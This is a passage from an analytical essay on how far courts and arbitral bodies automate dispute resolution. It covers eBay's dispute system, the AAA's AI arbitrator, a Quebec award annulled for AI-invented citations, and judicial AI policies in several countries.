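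Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett go much further, arguing that machines could translate broad standards into precise instructions for each situation, which they call "micro-directives". Huq objects that this assumes the law has a single goal, such as efficiency, when few questions of public law have one. Custody disputes also lack a single goal. A table that awarded points for income, distance and school results would give the parents a definite answer, but only because the people who wrote it had already decided what matters for every child.

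Splitting each case into its parts suggests where human review might end. In the deposit case, a court could stop reviewing decisions before they take effect once it has shown that the machine applies the depreciation rule correctly and reads the evidence well enough. The court would still need to offer a cheap rehearing, send unusual pleas to a judge, and have judges decide a random share of claims from scratch. If the tenant and landlord disagree about whether the stain was there when she moved in, and the photographs don't settle it, a judge should hear them both.

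In the custody case, human review of child support could end if the law sets the amount by a formula and the parents agree on their incomes. The judge should still decide where the girl lives, without a proposal from the machine. A proposal would save little of the time she ought to spend on that decision, and would make it easier for someone to cut that time.

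## How do courts and arbitral bodies divide the work today?

Private dispute services have automated much more of their work than courts have, partly because their users agree to it. Current arrangements range from a shopping site where software handles a whole class of disputes by itself to courts where judges may use AI to prepare a case but not to decide it.

### eBay's 60 million disputes

By 2010, eBay was handling more than 60 million disputes a year between buyers and sellers, and software resolved 90% of them without human help, according to *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010). At the time, Rule ran online dispute resolution at eBay and its payment company, PayPal. The figures are 16 years old, and they don't mean that software judged 54 million disputes a year.

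The two sides settled most of these disputes. *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017) describes three steps. First, software collects details of the problem and suggests likely solutions. It can also help before there is a dispute, for example by telling a buyer who is worried after four days that parcels from that seller's area usually take seven. Next, the buyer and seller negotiate through the site. If they can't agree, eBay or PayPal decides. Either side can move the dispute to the next step without the other's permission, so a seller can't avoid a decision by refusing to negotiate.

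eBay had little choice about automating. If it had hired 1,000 mediators, each would have faced 60,000 disputes a year, or about one every two minutes. The average dispute was over $100, and few people will pay $30 to resolve a $50 problem. eBay therefore paid for the system itself, and calculated that it more than recovered the cost through fewer calls to customer service and more trade.

One kind of dispute did come close to machine judgment. When a winning bidder failed to pay, software alone handled the seller's complaint and could give the buyer a "strike". Buyers who collected too many strikes in too short a time lost their accounts. Buyers could appeal by filling in a form, but they didn't know that the software automatically granted every first appeal. Staff read only second appeals. Because 98% of appeals were against a first strike, staff had only a few thousand to read each year,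 out of millions of cases.

This was a clever use of staff time, and it worked because forgiving a first strike did eBay very little harm. A benefits office couldn't copy it, since it would soon be paying everyone who filled in the form. And because eBay granted every first appeal, whether or not the strike was correct, it could not learn from those appeals how often the software had been wrong.

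Users agree to all this by accepting the site's terms. Rule concedes that they rarely see eBay as impartial, since it also sets their fees and decides whose listings to promote.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private arbitrations, lets a machine draft the decision. The system has been available since November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA trained it on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

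Both parties must opt in, or the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes what happens next:

1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The machine summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The machine writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties can comment on it for the arbitrator.
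4. The machine summarises and then analyses each main issue. The arbitrator can edit the summaries and give feedback on the analyses.
5. The machine drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues.

Letting the parties check the summaries is the best feature of this design. They know the facts better than any reviewer, and each has a strong reason to look for mistakes. If the benefits office had shown the cook its income figure before refusing her, she would have spotted the back pay at once.

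But the parties never see the machine's analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the machine gets the facts right but misreads the contract, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the award is final, and she may have read the machine's analysis before forming her own view. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that arbitrators could become reviewers of the machine's output and show the automation bias common among reviewers. Gorer also notes that arbitration awards are often confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the ones used for training were typical. If past arbitrators favoured certain contract clauses, the machine may favour them too.

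The AAA reports that cases cost 35–45% less and finish 20–25% sooner, but it describes these results as early and doesn't give the number of cases behind them. The results also don't include the hours an arbitrator still spends on each file, which would be better evidence of whether she decides the case herself. A case could finish sooner because the parties received their summaries within a day, or because the arbitrator skimmed the exhibits.

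In its account of the process, the AAA does not say how often arbitrators change the draft or how often a change affects who wins. These rates would be as ambiguous as any override rate, but without them outsiders have only the AAA's assurance that a human always decides.

Gorer also worries about a two-tier system, in which large claims get long human deliberation and small ones go to the machine. But the AAA plans to use the machine in other industries and for higher-value claims. Without it, a builder owed a few thousand dollars might not get arbitration at all.

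### An award with invented precedents

A Canadian case shows what can happen when an arbitrator uses AI without the parties' agreement. Centre de Santé Osman, which houses adults in care, claimed about C$1,225,000 from a Montreal health authority for 23 months without payment. Their contract required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the notice came in August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument and dismissed the claim as too late.

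In April 2026, a Quebec Superior Court judge set aside an arbitral award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

The evidence that Jeanniot had used AI came from the footnotes of his award, as nobody produced a log or an expert witness. He had cited an article that nobody could find, three court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and an arbitration award that Quebec's legal information service confirmed did not exist. He cited no other authorities to support his legal reasoning. The judge concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and had failed to check the result.

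In Quebec, an arbitrator's use of AI is not in itself a ground for annulling an award. A court there can't annul an award for legal errors, but it can if the arbitrator departed from the agreed procedure. One judge reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide and write the reasons. The departure must be significant, so a court weighs how serious it was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. An arbitrator may still use research assistants or a reliable AI tool, and a court might uphold an award if the AI's part was small or concerned a minor point.

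Jeanniot gives a different account. According to Mayer Brown, he told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check. If so, a human had already decided the case before the tool added anything. Invented citations prove that nobody checked them, but not who decided the case.

The judge thought that a closer look at the authorities might have made Jeanniot reconsider. As an earlier Quebec judgment had observed, people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it in writing. An arbitrator who looks for real precedents might find one against his view, but a tool asked to support that view will do so.

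It might also have confirmed his view. When the court rejected the claimants' other argument in the same judgment, it cited a real appeal decision that upheld a contractual notice period of 120 days. A new arbitrator could therefore read real cases and dismiss the claim again. The award might have survived under English law for that reason, since Mayer Brown explains that a challenger there must show that the tribunal might well have decided differently without the irregularity.

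Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without a glaring error such as an invented case. In practice, the Canadian approach catches careless arbitrators. But if an arbitrator had a better tool write the whole award with genuine citations, the losing side would find nothing wrong in the footnotes. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to record how they used AI, but an arbitrator who had let AI decide the case would have little reason to keep an honest record.

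The AAA's tool does more in every case than Jeanniot says his did. But parties in AAA cases, unlike those in Jeanniot's, agree to the machine's role, know that it drafts the award and check part of its work. The Quebec judgment rests on respect for what the parties chose, so an award made under the AAA's rules would probably be safer from this kind of challenge.

Even if two French companies agreed to let a machine settle their dispute, as Vos would allow competent businesses to do, a human would still have to make the actual decision. French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, and Mayer Brown thinks a court there could annul an award that AI had in effect decided.

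### Estonia's robot judge

Estonia has no AI judge, though it is often cited as a country where a machine already decides small claims. The story comes from a 2019 article in *Wired*, which reported that the justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" for disputes worth less than €7,000. In 2022 the ministry published a correction saying that it was not developing an AI judge and that no such project had existed. It was looking for ways to automate procedural steps in the courts.

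A court can automate much of its work without automating judgment. Software can check that a creditor has completed the form and paid the fee, and it can issue a payment order if the debtor doesn't object. But if the debtor says she never received the goods, someone has to decide whom to believe.

### Abu Dhabi and China

Abu Dhabi may come closer to having a machine draft court decisions. In July 2026 its judicial department announced an AI platform that it called the first of its kind in the world. The platform is meant to help produce judicial decisions under full human supervision and verification, according to Erin (2026) in *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ*, which cites the state news agency. The department plans to introduce it in phases over 18 months, and Erin gives September 2027 as the start.

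Erin's report doesn't mention which cases the platform will handle or whether the parties can refuse it. "Full verification" could mean that a judge reads the file and reaches her own view, or that she has nine minutes to approve a draft. The department expects faster decisions, which is a warning sign if they are faster because the judge spends less time on the papers, as in the small-claims example.

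Chinese courts have used a different arrangement for several years, with software checking judges' proposed sentences. The software finds similar past cases, suggests a range and can warn a judge whose proposed sentence falls outside it. In some courts the warning also goes to the judge's superiors. In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court instructed courts that AI must never decide in place of a judge, however advanced it becomes, and that users may decline its help.

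A country can forbid machines to decide cases and still give them considerable influence over the outcomes. The judge formally decides the sentence, but a judge whose superiors hear about every unusual sentence has a reason to avoid them, even when an unusual defendant deserves one. The software may make sentencing more consistent, but it may also preserve old sentencing habits, as Crootof feared.

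### "Support but not replace"

India's Supreme Court has drafted the most detailed rules, with 57 provisions, in regulations dated June 2026. *Beyond the Courtroom*, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, reports that the draft requires AI to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment" and holds only the human decision-maker accountable. Anyone who submits AI output as evidence in its own right must disclose where it came from. A month later the court criticised two company law tribunals for treating material invented by an AI as precedent. Like the Canadian award, those decisions had a human decision-maker, but the invented material still got through.

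The Kluwer post discusses where assistance ends and adjudication begins, and cites a 2025 survey of international arbitration which suggests that practitioners see a gradual transition between the two. In the survey, 77% of respondents were comfortable with AI helping to calculate damages, costs and interest, and 66% supported using it to summarise the parties' submissions. Anyone can check a calculation by redoing it, but someone who reads only a summary can't tell what it leaves out.

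A working group at the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, took a similar position in April 2025. According to Mayer Brown, it reported that human control over decisions is essential to preserving the judge's role.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says that AI in the courts of England and Wales will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI and Vos's chosen successor, issued it in October 2026. AI may not determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access.

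The judiciary has tested AI on tasks such as transcribing hearings, summarising documents, building chronologies and redacting names. HMCTS (2026), the courts service, is exploring similar uses. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judiciary's pilots also examined how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. Those are the right things to measure, but neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports any figures from the pilots.

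Rose reports that, under the statement, the responsible judge must check, verify and approve anything that an AI produces for judicial work. A chronology with page references is quick to verify because the judge can look up each entry, though she may still miss an event that the machine left out. A summary is much harder to verify. If a judge needs ten hours to read a 300-page file and 15 minutes to read the machine's summary, she still has to read the whole file to be sure that the summary omits nothing important, so the machine saves her no time. Judges will probably settle for spot checks, which don't fully verify the summary, and the rule doesn't help them decide how many are enough.

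### What limits the machine?

| Arrangement | Machine's part | Human's part | Main limit on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay, unpaid items | Handles the complaint and issues strikes | Reads second appeals | Subject |
| eBay, other disputes | Diagnoses the problem and runs the negotiation | Buyer and seller settle, or eBay or PayPal decides | Whether the parties agree |
| AAA's AI arbitrator | Summarises, analyses and drafts the award | Revises and signs it | Subject and consent |
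| Abu Dhabi, planned | Helps produce decisions | Verifies them | Human verification |
| China | Suggests sentences and warns of unusual ones | Decides | Task |
| India, draft rules | Assists the court | Decides and is accountable | Task |
| England and Wales | Transcribes, summarises and organises | Verifies every output and decides | Task |

Case value matters less than one might expect. eBay used the same system for disputes over a $5 magazine and a $50,000 car. The AAA plans to add higher-value claims, which implies that it began with smaller ones, but it describes eligible cases only by type.

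Private services have gone furthest in automating decisions because their users consent to it. Courts can't rely on consent so easily, because many of the people before them never chose to be there, and in Europe data protection law further limits what public bodies may automate. Courts have instead mostly restricted which tasks AI may do. These restrictions get harder to apply as the permitted tasks move closer to the decision. For example, a machine that chooses which facts appear in a summary may influence the judge as much as one that proposes a result.

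None of these arrangements appears to base the machine's limits on measured accuracy, and none of these bodies seems to have published a confidence threshold or a condition for ending human review. In England and India, the current approach requires a human to decide however good the machine becomes. eBay had a person look at unpaid-item cases at the second appeal. It chose that point because so few buyers got that far, not because anyone had shown that the earlier decisions were right.

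The AAA could measure accuracy more easily than any of the others. It has a machine's draft and a human's final award for every case, so it could count how often the arbitrator changed the winner or the amount. It could also pay a second arbitrator to re-decide a random sample blind. If the second arbitrator disagreed with the first as often as with the machine, that would be some evidence about whether the first arbitrator's review was adding anything.
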